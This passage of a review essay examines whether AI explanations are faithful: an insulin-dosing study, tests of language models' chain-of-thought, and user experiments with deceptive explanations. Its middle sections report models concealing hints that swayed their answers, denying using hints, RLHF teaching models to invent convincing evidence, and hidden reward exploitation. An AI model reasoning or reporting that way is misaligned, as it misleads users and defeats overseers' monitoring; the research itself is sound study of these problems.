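The penalties changed the explanations a good deal. In one case, a patient's insulin before lunch had gone down from 6 units to 3 the day before, and the blood sugar reading after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original method reported that this combination lowered the recommended dose. With the penalties, it reported that the combination raised the dose. He and colleagues call the first version wrong because medical knowledge rules out a negative effect here. But the penalties changed only the explanation, so if the combination did lower the network's recommended dose, the first version was faithful and the corrected one was not.

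Three endocrinologists then graded both versions on 40 cases without knowing which was which. They named the three inputs that should matter most for each dose, and the share of their picks that appeared in the explanation's top ten rose from 58.6% to 80.6%. The share of items with the right input, direction and size of effect rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. The graders judged what was right by medical guidance and their own expertise. The penalties came from similar guidance, so higher marks were to be expected whether or not the explanations had become more accurate about the network.

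The paper's main text gives no score for how well either version matches the network. The closest check is a permutation test, which shuffles an input's values and measures how much worse the network's predictions get. The test confirmed that earlier insulin doses mattered, which broadly agrees with the explanations. This offers some reassurance about which inputs the network uses overall, but the test can't show whether an input's effect is positive or negative, or whether the explanation for a particular patient is right.

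He and colleagues judged rival methods in the same way. They faulted SHAP for finding no significant link between a patient's age and the dose, which contradicts medical knowledge. SHAP may have missed the link, or the network may make little use of age. The rule about missing records raises a similar doubt. A missing reading can be informative, for example if nurses measure blood sugar less often in patients who seem well, and a network could learn to rely on that. Doctors would want to know about such a shortcut, but the penalty would tend to hide it.

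### What the clinicians did with the explanations

He and colleagues also tested the final version on eight clinicians, four junior and four more experienced. Each chose insulin doses for 40 cases, first from the patient's record alone, then with the network's recommended dose, and finally with both the dose and its explanation. At least a week passed between rounds. The dose recommended by a panel of three specialists counted as correct.

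| What the clinicians saw | Average distance from the specialists' dose | Confidence, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's record | 1.14 units | 7.18 |
| Record and recommended dose | 1.01 units | 7.79 |
| Record, recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 units | 8.49 |

The recommended dose alone didn't significantly improve accuracy, while the dose and explanation together did, mainly among the junior clinicians. He and colleagues suggest that explanations may therefore be indispensable in some settings. But comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of the explanation, and the gain in accuracy between them wasn't significant. The explanations more clearly increased confidence. Everyone also saw the explanations last, after working through the same cases twice, so some of the improvement may come from practice. He and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed order might have had a small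 effect.

The researchers then tested faulty explanations on 10 cases. They shuffled the scores among the inputs, had experts confirm that none of the results were medically plausible, and didn't tell the clinicians that the explanations were faulty. On a measure that combined accuracy and confidence, the benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, and junior clinicians were especially vulnerable. So the clinicians were responding to the content of the explanations, not just to their presence.

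He and colleagues conclude that explanations need medical knowledge built in. Their test can't fully support that, because the shuffled explanations were both medically absurd and false about the network. To find out whether faithfulness matters, they would also have to show clinicians explanations that make medical sense but misdescribe the network, and explanations that describe it correctly but look medically odd. The most important cases would be those where the network recommends a bad dose, since a sensible-looking explanation could persuade a junior doctor to accept it.

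### When medical knowledge breaks a tie

He and colleagues have a reasonable case for their method. Explanations that contradict basic medicine can confuse doctors, and an explanation method can produce such contradictions through its own errors even when the network is behaving sensibly. They say their penalties narrow the possible explanations to those that medical professionals find acceptable. This narrowing doesn't measurably reduce faithfulness if the remaining explanations fit the network as well as the ones the penalties ruled out.

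Suppose the altered copies of a record always change two inputs together, and the joint effect on the dose is +1. Any scores a and b that add up to 1 then fit perfectly. If, according to medical knowledge, the second input shouldn't matter, the method can minimise (a + b − 1)² + λb². The minimum is at a = 1 and b = 0 for every positive λ, so the misfit stays at zero, whereas in the earlier calculation it grew with λ.

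Ties like this are plausible in the insulin study. With d inputs, the method has to find d² + d scores, or 2,550 for 50 inputs. If it makes fewer altered copies than that, many different sets of scores can fit them equally well. Medical knowledge may be a better basis for choosing among these sets than a general preference for short explanations. But that choice is still a guess about the network, and it works only if the network has learned the medicine. In the example with two inputs, the network might be using only the second one, and copies that changed the inputs separately would reveal this.

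A developer can check whether the penalties only break ties by making fresh altered copies and comparing how well the explanations fit them with and without the penalties. If the fit is equally good, the penalties haven't measurably reduced faithfulness. If the penalties make it worse, the developer has traded faithfulness for agreement with doctors, and the drop in fit measures how much. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) show in *Deceptive AI Explanations* why the developer also has to compare individual scores. If an explanation consistently doubles some scores and halves others, someone who has learned the pattern can still predict the model's decisions from it, even though the scores are far from their true values.

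The reversed sign in the lunchtime case can be tested directly. The developer runs the network on four versions of the patient's record: one with neither change, one with only the cut in insulin, one with only the rise in blood sugar, and one with both. The effect of the combination, beyond what each change does separately, is

f(both) − f(insulin cut) − f(sugar rise) + f(neither)

If the network recommended 4.6, 4.2, 5.6 and 5.0 units in that order, the result would be −0.2, so the original explanation would have the right sign and the medically corrected one would have the wrong sign. If the network recommended 5.2 instead of 4.6 units for both changes together, the result would be +0.4, and the penalty would have corrected a real error in the explanation. The explanation method averages this quantity over many settings of the other inputs, so the developer would have to repeat the test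 across those settings.

If the network does get the sign wrong, the medical rule should be built into the network's training. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) applies this approach to disagreement between explanation methods by training the model itself so that the methods agree more. Retraining the dosing network on medical rules could reduce its accuracy somewhat, and the developer would have to test it again. But if a doctor then read that rising blood sugar had raised the dose, the explanation would describe something the network does.

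## How far language models' accounts of their own reasoning can be trusted

He and colleagues needed a separate method to explain their dosing network because it outputs only numbers. A language model can write its own rationale, which readers may be tempted to take as a report from the system itself.

### Why a rationale can differ from the computation

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Sarkar (2024) points out in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that it writes explanations the same way. When a user asks why it gave an answer, the model runs again and predicts text that would suit the request. If it has no access to a record of the calculations behind the answer, the new text can't report them. Sarkar calls such text an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it seems to describe.

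The argument works best for explanations written after the answer. Sarkar thinks asking for both at once makes no difference. But when the reasoning comes first, the model predicts its answer partly from that reasoning, so the reasoning can affect the result.

Researchers can test whether a model relies on the reasoning it writes. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four tests that Lanham and colleagues developed in 2023. They asked for the answer without any reasoning, inserted mistakes into the reasoning, rephrased it, or replaced it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same despite the filler or the mistakes, the model probably wasn't relying on what it wrote. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), such tests suggest that written reasoning may be unfaithful, especially in larger models. It also cites Boppana and colleagues,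 who found that a model can go on writing long after it has settled on an answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit had to be 5, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught at school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

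The school method works, so the model's explanation was a correct account of how to add, but not of how the model had added. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing them. This is one sum in one small model, and the tracing method is an approximation. Still, it shows that a model can give a right answer and a sensible explanation that bears little relation to how it got the answer.

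### The hint test

Outside researchers usually can't look inside a commercial model, so many of them use hints instead. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added cues to questions, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that the cues changed the models' answers although the written reasoning never mentioned them. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, runs the test like this:

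1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Pick a wrong option at random and ask again with a hint that points to it, for example that a Stanford professor favours option C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. The share that does is the faithfulness rate.

Chen and colleagues applied the test in 2025 to two reasoning models, which are trained to write long reasoning before they answer. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also describes documented cases in which a model wrote that it saw no hints in the question while using one.

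Young's own tests covered 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by kind of hint, with 79.4% for a leaked answer key, 53.9% for a professor's opinion, and 35.5% for a claim about the model's own earlier answer.

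These numbers are higher than Chen's, but they don't show that models have become more honest since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's tests, almost double its score in Chen's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledging them, and possible updates to the model. Within Young's study, the newer DeepSeek and Qwen models did better than the older ones, which is better evidence of progress, though it comes from only two pairs of models.

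How often a model is found to acknowledge a hint depends heavily on how "acknowledge" is defined. Young's main measure, which used another language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, gave Qwen3.5-27B a score of 68.3%. A second measure, which began by accepting any mention of certain key words, gave the same model 98.9%. If the reasoning includes a note that a professor favours C, a promise to check, and then a medical argument for C, it mentions the hint, but a reader will think the medical argument determined the answer.

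Readers who see only the final answer learn even less. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hints, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young concludes that the models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler possibility is that they have learned to write answers that argue for an option without explaining how they chose it.

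A faithfulness rate also doesn't measure how often a model follows hints. Qwen3.5-27B switched to the hinted answer on 44.6% of hinted questions, and Seed-1.6-Flash on 22.4%. Multiplying each figure by the share of switches the model didn't acknowledge gives about 14% for both. So although Qwen's reasoning looks much more faithful, a user would encounter unacknowledged influence about equally often with either model.

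Some researchers think the test is too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to look harder at option C and find an argument that settles the question. A rationale that gave only that argument would be incomplete but not false. A doctor would still want to know about the hint, because the model chose a different answer without it.

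### How training can reward convincing rationales

Developers commonly train language models on human feedback. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and further training makes highly rated outputs more likely. The raters see the text but not the computation that produced it, so they may reward a rationale simply for being persuasive.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Another wrote programs. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and 10 students who could program to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes for each answer. The students had ten minutes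 for each program and could run their own tests on it. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

| What the training rewarded | Rise in outputs people approved | Wrong outputs people accepted before training | Wrong outputs people accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and arguments that a model of human judges would accept | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
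| Answers that a model of chatbot users' preferences would favour | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs that pass the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs barely became more correct. After the training in the top row, people misjudged 58.5% of the answers, more than they would have by tossing a coin. The trained model's arguments contradicted themselves less often, and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case it made up statistics about the economics of academic publishing, and the reader cited them as a reason for agreeing. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

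The models in this experiment were small even for 2024, the readers were rushed, and the reward for programs only imitated human judgement. The experiment shows that ordinary training can have this effect, but not how large the effect is in current systems. It also measured how convincing the arguments were, not how faithfully they reflected the models' reasoning.

Later work suggests that removing human raters from training doesn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues studied training that rewards only the final answer. According to Young, this training made reasoning modestly more faithful at first, but the improvement then levelled off. When the training taught models to exploit hints for a higher reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. A reward for the answer alone doesn't depend on whether the reasoning accurately describes how the model reached it.

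### Tests on medical questions

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of existing tests, calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate language models' clinical reasoning. The closest it found to a solution was *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), which tested three commercial models on 100 questions in the style of American medical licensing exams. The researchers added a line to each question stating that a particular option was correct. The table shows the results when that option was wrong.

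| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Fall in accuracy | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost none |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost none |

The missing acknowledgements are more worrying than the model's acceptance of what its user states as fact, which isn't very surprising. If a doctor pastes in a referral letter with the wrong diagnosis, the model may repeat the diagnosis and support it with symptoms, and she may count this as a second opinion. Afolabi and colleagues searched for acknowledgements by keyword, so they may have missed subtle ones. They also tried a less obvious cue, a run of examples in which the correct answer was always option B, and it had almost no effect.

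In another test, each model had to support every step of its reasoning with a quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. The researchers also report that blacking out passages improved predictions more often than it harmed them, but this result depends on measuring improvement only among the questions a model had originally got wrong, which for ChatGPT-5 were 8 out of 100. Overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

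Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six mostly smaller models and 150 questions. Each model listed the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one at a time. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. Removing a symptom changed it least often (19.2%). Removals changed correct answers less often (21.2%) than wrong ones (39.8%), and the researchers suggest that models may reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify those answers afterwards.

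Low figures like these don't necessarily mean that the rationales are unfaithful. A model might diagnose pneumonia whenever a patient has at least two of four signs. For a patient with all four, a rationale that lists them is faithful, but it scores zero because removing any one sign leaves three and doesn't change the diagnosis. Easy cases often contain more evidence than a diagnosis needs, which could also explain why correct answers scored lower.

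Random variation has the opposite effect. When Bolla and colleagues put the same question to a model ten times, an average of 73% to 96% of the runs gave the same answer, depending on the model. Some answers would therefore have changed even if nobody had removed anything. The paper's worked example counts removing "DiGeorge syndrome" as having changed the answer, although its summary of the case never names that syndrome. Bolla and colleagues found that less consistent models' answers seemed to depend more on the cited concepts, but unstable answers alone would produce that pattern.

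Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, dealt with this better by collecting 50 responses to each version of a question. They measured how much removing a detail shifted the whole spread of answers:

effect = Σ P′(y) · ln(P′(y) / P(y)), summed over the possible answers y

P(y) is how often the model gives answer y to the original question, and P′(y) is how often it does so without the detail. If a model splits 90–10 between two treatments with the detail and 50–50 without it, the detail's effect is about 0.51. The faithfulness score is the correlation between each detail's effect and how often the explanations cite that detail. A score of 1 means that the explanations cite details in line with their effects, and 0 means no such relationship.

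On 30 medical exam questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30, though the differences between the models are uncertain with so few questions. One question described a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, refused hospital meals and needed long-term treatment. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it and always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. These models are now old, but the method is more careful than counting changed answers at separating what a model cites from what influences it.

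### Hidden use of a patient's race or sex

An omission is especially serious if the rationale leaves out the patient's race or sex, because discrimination can then pass for clinical judgement. In an example from hiring, Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never sex.

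The results were different in medicine. Demographic details had little effect on the two GPT models' answers to exam questions, and the explanations rarely cited these details, so they left out little of the details' influence. Exam questions may be a weak test, since they are written to have one clearly correct answer.

Decisions about which emergency patients to see first leave more room for judgement. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an audit of five commercial models in which changing only the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of the answers. It also cites an audit that found harmful changes in priority for patients who had a psychiatric history or were homeless, but no such effect of race. It warns that researchers rarely check how many answers change when the same question is repeated. If 10% of a model's answers change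 on repetition alone, a figure of 9.9% is no evidence of bias, but 43.8% would be.

A changed answer shows that gender influenced the model, but not that the model concealed this. To establish concealment, researchers also have to read the rationales, as Matton and colleagues did. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a model given a patient's demographic details may also keep the same answer but add assumptions to its rationale about her pain or willingness to take medicine. An audit that compared only the answers would miss these assumptions.

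Researchers with access to a model's internals don't have to depend on what it writes. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) found that one small model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, stores a patient's gender in a fairly specific place, while race is more spread out. Researchers can alter this information inside the model and see how it affects clinical tasks. Other models may store it differently, and hospitals that buy commercial systems usually can't run this test.

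### When a model needs to write out its reasoning

Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model couldn't have reached the answer without it. Suppose a child weighs 18 kg and needs 15 mg of a drug per kg each day, split into three doses. A model writes that 18 × 15 = 270 and 270 ÷ 3 = 90, so each dose is 90 mg. If a researcher changes the 270 to 240 and the model then answers 80 mg, it is using the written number.

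*Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies, by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx, which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the influence of written reasoning to task difficulty, and tests that influence by inserting errors and checking whether they carry through. This may partly explain the poor faithfulness results on medical exams. The models in Afolabi's study got 86% to 92% of the questions right, and may have been able to answer many without working through any steps.

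Even necessary reasoning can leave things out. In the dosing example, the arithmetic is faithful, but the model may have taken the figure of 15 mg per kg from a drug company's leaflet in the prompt. A doctor who checked only the arithmetic wouldn't find out where the figure came from.

For some purposes, a model's stated reasoning doesn't have to be complete. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that even inexact accounts of the computation can help people monitor a model for misbehaviour, because they often contain signs of trouble. A monitor can act on a suspicious statement in the reasoning, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

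### Rationales as arguments

A rationale can also be useful as an argument for the answer, however the model reached it. In Sarkar's example of a system that writes spreadsheet formulas, the user mostly needs to know what the formula does and whether it is right, and an explanation of the model's internal workings would probably just confuse her. Similarly, a doctor who reads that an X-ray shows a shadow in the left lung can look for it herself, whether or not the model relied on the shadow.

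Sarkar suggests that a system asked to explain an answer should say that it can't explain its own behaviour, and then offer arguments for and against the answer. The doctor would then know what kind of text she is reading, and the arguments against might make her look again. But she would no longer have any reason to treat the rationale as evidence about the model.

The argument is useful only if she can check it against something other than the model. Sarkar describes how New York lawyers submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real. It replied that they were, and that he could find them in two well-known legal databases. Searching either database would have shown him that they didn't exist.

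## Whether people notice that an explanation is wrong

The lawyer could have caught the invented cases by looking them up. If people usually caught errors in explanations, pragmatists would have less to worry about, because people would reject bad explanations before they did much harm. In experiments, people outside medicine caught some errors and missed others.

The knowledge people need to catch an error depends on the kind of error. Someone who knows the subject can recognise an incorrect explanation, but may see nothing wrong with an unfaithful one.

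### Hiding the model's real reasons

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested unfaithful explanations on domain experts. According to Schneider and colleagues, the black box in that study used prohibited information such as race and gender, and the explanations hid this. An explanation can hide the use of race by citing something correlated with it, such as a postcode. Lakkaraju and Bastani found that misleading explanations could get the experts to trust a model they had good reason to reject.

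Knowing the subject does little to help people notice that an explanation is wrong. A legal expert who reads that a model's decision depended on a defendant's past arrests sees a sensible reason, and can't tell from the explanation that the model actually used race. She would have to test the model, for example by changing the defendant's race and keeping everything else the same.

Schneider and colleagues also misled people about the model's output. Their model classified film reviews as positive or negative and highlighted the words that supported its classification. For some reviews, the researchers reported the opposite label and highlighted the words that supported that label instead. One reviewer enjoyed a film but complained that an actor was miscast, and the researchers labelled this review negative. The explanation was unfaithful because the model had classified the review as positive,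 and it also supported an incorrect reading of the review.

The researchers recruited 200 people to judge 25 verdicts each, then excluded those who rushed or always gave the same answer, leaving 140. Participants rated how much they agreed that each verdict was correct on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.74 for true verdicts and 3.58 for switched ones, a statistically significant but tiny difference. Anyone can tell whether a review is favourable by reading it, so careless reading may explain much of this result. Nobody saw the switched verdicts without highlighting, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations contributed.

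Detection programs trained on labelled examples did better, identifying altered verdicts and explanations with over 80% accuracy, although they rarely exceeded 60% when the alterations were very slight (guessing would give 50%). Some forms of deception can't be detected without knowledge of the subject. If a system always calls cats dogs and dogs cats, and explains each verdict to match, someone who knows nothing about either animal can't distinguish it from an honest system. In other cases, software could find inconsistencies in the explanations without such knowledge if the researchers knew roughly how the model was built.

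### Arguments for false headlines

Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any claim. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested how such arguments affect people's beliefs about the news. Their 589 American participants each rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then change their ratings. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either a verdict alone or a verdict with an explanation.

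The main analysis used 11,780 ratings of news headlines. A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation made the deception more effective, raising belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowering belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and the difference may partly reflect how much room the ratings had to move. Someone who already rates a true headline 4.5 can raise that rating by only 0.5 after an honest explanation, but can lower it by 3.5 after a deceptive one.

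Danry and colleagues also checked whether people noticed bad logic. An explanation is logically valid if the verdict has to be true whenever the explanation is. Suppose a headline says that a hospital opened on Monday. "False, because it opened on Friday" is valid, but "false, because many residents dislike the mayor" is not. When the AI system argued for a false headline, people believed the headline 0.35 points less if the argument was invalid than if it was valid. When it argued against a true headline, people also believed the headline slightly less if the argument was invalid, but the difference wasn't significant. So people may notice bad logic only some of the time.

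People who did well on a test of careful thinking weren't measurably better protected against deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic of a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation, perhaps because they overestimated what they knew.

These results are about incorrect explanations, not unfaithful ones. GPT-3, an early language model, wrote both the honest and the deceptive explanations by completing phrases such as "This is false because". The researchers had supplied the verdicts, so even the honest explanations didn't describe how the model had reached a verdict.

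### The trust miscalibration gap

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, ran a similar comparison with a newer model, Llama 3.3. Each of 205 participants saw 40 multiple-choice exam questions, each with an AI system's answer and an explanation. The answer was right for 10 questions and wrong for 30, and Llama wrote explanations supporting whichever answer the researchers supplied. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on.

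One sample explanation supports the wrong answer that the epiglottis keeps food out of the airway by moving upward. It compares the epiglottis to a smart lid and cites a well-known physiology textbook. The epiglottis does act as a lid, but it folds down. A reader who remembers only that it acts as a lid may well be convinced.

Fan and colleagues define the trust miscalibration gap for a question q and a style of explanation s as

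ΔT(q, s) = average trust in the wrong answer, explained in style s − average trust in the right answer

If people can tell right answers from wrong ones, the gap is large and negative. A gap of zero means they trust both equally, and a positive gap means they trust wrong answers more. The table shows the same subtraction for averages over many questions and styles.

| Ratings included | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
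|---|---|---|---|
| Based on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | −0.06 |
| Based on the participant's own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | −1.29 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 | −1.29 |
| Hard questions | 4.73 | 4.53 | +0.20 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |

Across all ratings, people trusted right answers about 0.37 points more than wrong ones on a seven-point scale, so they could tell the difference, but only a little. Fan and colleagues emphasise the near-zero gap in the top row, but that row includes only the roughly 65% of ratings that people said they had based on the explanation. Someone who recognised a wrong answer from her own knowledge would say so, and her low rating would count in the second row.

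More worryingly, participants trusted wrong answers more than right ones on hard questions, and in health and business. They probably couldn't check these answers themselves, so they had to judge them by how convincing the explanations sounded.

People tended to trust wrong answers most when the explanation cited sources or statistics in a neutral tone. The most persuasive combination of features produced a gap of +0.91, while flattery and sympathy were generally less persuasive than a neutral tone. The exact ranking is uncertain because the 126 combinations averaged only about 45 ratings of wrong answers each.

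People with a large negative gap can still be vulnerable to wrong answers. Participants who strongly trusted AI beforehand rated their trust in wrong answers at 4.61 and in right ones at 5.78, a gap of −1.17, so they distinguished the two better than most participants. But they trusted wrong answers more than participants with less initial trust did, which is why Fan and colleagues consider them especially vulnerable. If people act on advice whenever their trust is above some level, how much they trust wrong answers matters more than the gap.

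### Misleading people without false reasons

To persuade people to take worse routes, Masters and colleagues used findings about which explanations people like. They showed 50 people maps with several routes, each marked with its travel time, and asked them to choose a route. An AI agent then recommended a route, typically a longer one, and the participants chose again.

One agent talked at length about things like topography and traffic lights, all truthfully, but gave no real reason for its choice. Another compared its route only with even slower ones. Each of these agents changed people's minds over 43% of the time. The rate was 15% for an agent that discussed formulas, 18% for one that praised the driver's refined taste, and only 10.7% for a comparison agent that also recommended a bad route but ranked the routes by speed in a table.

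The agents' main false claim was that the recommended route was better. Fact-checking their reasons wouldn't have helped, since these were mostly true but irrelevant or selective. Participants could have caught the bad advice by checking the times on the map. Yet when asked which agent they would install in their own car, 78% chose one of the two most persuasive.

Masters and colleagues highlight that 88% of participants changed their minds at least once, but that figure depends on how many recommendations each person saw. If each recommendation had an independent 10.7% chance of changing a person's mind, about 90% of people would change their minds at least once over 20 recommendations. The difference between 43% and 10.7% is better evidence, although part of it may come from the comparison agent's table, which made it easy to see how slow its route was.

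### False lessons that outlast the AI system

In the experiments with headlines, exam questions and routes, the misleading explanations supported bad advice. *Don't Be Fooled* (2025) tested incorrect explanations that came with correct advice. Its 160 participants picked up flawed reasoning from these explanations, performed worse while working with the AI system, and afterwards knew less about how to do the task.

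Suppose an app correctly identifies a mushroom as poisonous but gives its red cap as the reason. The user is right to leave that mushroom alone, but she may later pick a poisonous brown one when she doesn't have the app.

This is a problem for anyone who defends an inaccurate explanation because it led to the right decision, as the false claim about treatment X did in the clinician's first choice.

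### Errors that people caught

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) found that people don't accept just any explanation. The 327 participants, 286 of whom gave valid answers, played a social media administrator looking for offensive tweets. Each person labelled 15 tweets alone, then labelled them again with help from a classifier that was 97%, 76% or 3% accurate.

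Depending on the group, the classifier highlighted the four words that mattered most to its decision, four random words, or none. The random highlights were unfaithful and often looked like nonsense. The last column of the table shows how often people switched to the classifier's label when their own was correct and the classifier's was wrong.

| Classifier's accuracy | Highlighted words | Self-reported trust | Switches to a wrong label |
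|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Most important | 2.7 | 36% |
| | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| | None | 3.0 | 6% |
| 76% | Most important | 2.6 | 12% |
| | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| 3% | Most important | 1.9 | 7% |
| | Random | 2.0 | 7% |
| | None | 2.0 | 9% |

The classifier's accuracy affected self-reported trust more than the explanations did. Highlighting random words lowered trust in the classifier that was 76% accurate, while faithful highlights didn't. Both kinds of highlighting lowered trust in the 97% accurate classifier. People distrusted the 3% accurate classifier, which got nearly every tweet wrong, whatever it highlighted. Schneider and colleagues cite a similar finding by Nourani and colleagues that poor explanations made people think a model was less accurate, regardless of its actual accuracy.

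Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Would You Suggest That?* that noticing a false explanation can depend on having others to compare it with. They asked 99 people to imagine being a reporter who uses AI assistants to choose headlines. Some of the assistants gave deliberately false reasons for their suggestions. Participants trusted all the responses about equally when they rated them one at a time, but put the false justifications below the honest ones when they ranked responses side by side. They still preferred a false justification to a response in which the assistant merely claimed to have thought carefully.

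The participants may have noticed only that the deliberately false justifications seemed odd or irrelevant beside the others, not that they were unfaithful. Sharma and colleagues also assumed that the honest justifications described the models' reasoning, although language models often describe themselves inaccurately. Outside an experiment, people usually see one explanation at a time, so the separate ratings are probably a better guide to everyday use.

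### What makes an error noticeable

These results fit together if people mainly notice faults that are visible in the explanation itself. Randomly highlighted words look wrong even to someone who knows nothing about the classifier, but a fluent argument with a textbook citation doesn't. This reading is plausible, but the experiments used different tasks, models and measures, and none tested it directly.

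Papenmeier and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test explanations that look meaningful but are unfaithful, which are the ones a pragmatist might want to allow. Users distrust explanations made of random words, but that isn't very reassuring, because nobody proposes giving users such explanations.

People also need a way to check the answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022), people solved mazes with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Highlighting a path through the maze reduced overreliance when the mazes were hard. This seems to conflict with Fan and colleagues' results, in which participants did worst on hard questions. But people can check a marked path much faster than they can find one themselves, whereas a textbook citation is easy to believe and slow to check. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen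 and colleagues, 2024) likewise urges caution with explanations in tasks where people find the result inherently hard to evaluate.

Motivation probably also affects whether people notice errors. Papenmeier and colleagues describe a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues in which people were more likely to grant a request if it came with a reason, and a nonsensical reason worked almost as well as a meaningful one. When granting the request had more serious consequences, the meaningful reason worked better. Online volunteers who rate film reviews or exam answers have little at stake, so they may miss errors they would catch when making an important decision of their own.

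### Saying and doing

Several of these experiments asked people how much they trusted an AI system, which isn't the same as observing whether they follow its advice. The participants in *When AI Persuades* never had to answer the exam questions themselves. By contrast, Masters and colleagues recorded which routes people chose.

Papenmeier and colleagues measured both trust and behaviour, and the results pointed in opposite directions. With the 97% classifier, people who saw no highlights reported more trust than those who saw faithful ones (3.0 against 2.7), but they switched to its wrong labels far less often (6% against 36%). Each group had only about 32 people, and each person had about one chance to follow a mistake. The researchers call their measure of behaviour ambiguous and want further tests of it. If the result holds up, faithful explanations made people more likely to follow the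 classifier's mistakes, although anyone relying on the questionnaire alone would have concluded that the explanations made people more cautious.

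## What explanations do to the decisions of clinicians and patients

Clinicians know more medicine than most of the volunteers in these experiments, and their mistakes do more harm, so they might be better at rejecting bad advice. An explanation could help by giving them something to check, or it could make bad advice more convincing. To find out which, we first need to know how often clinicians follow wrong advice given without an explanation.

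### Wrong advice without explanations

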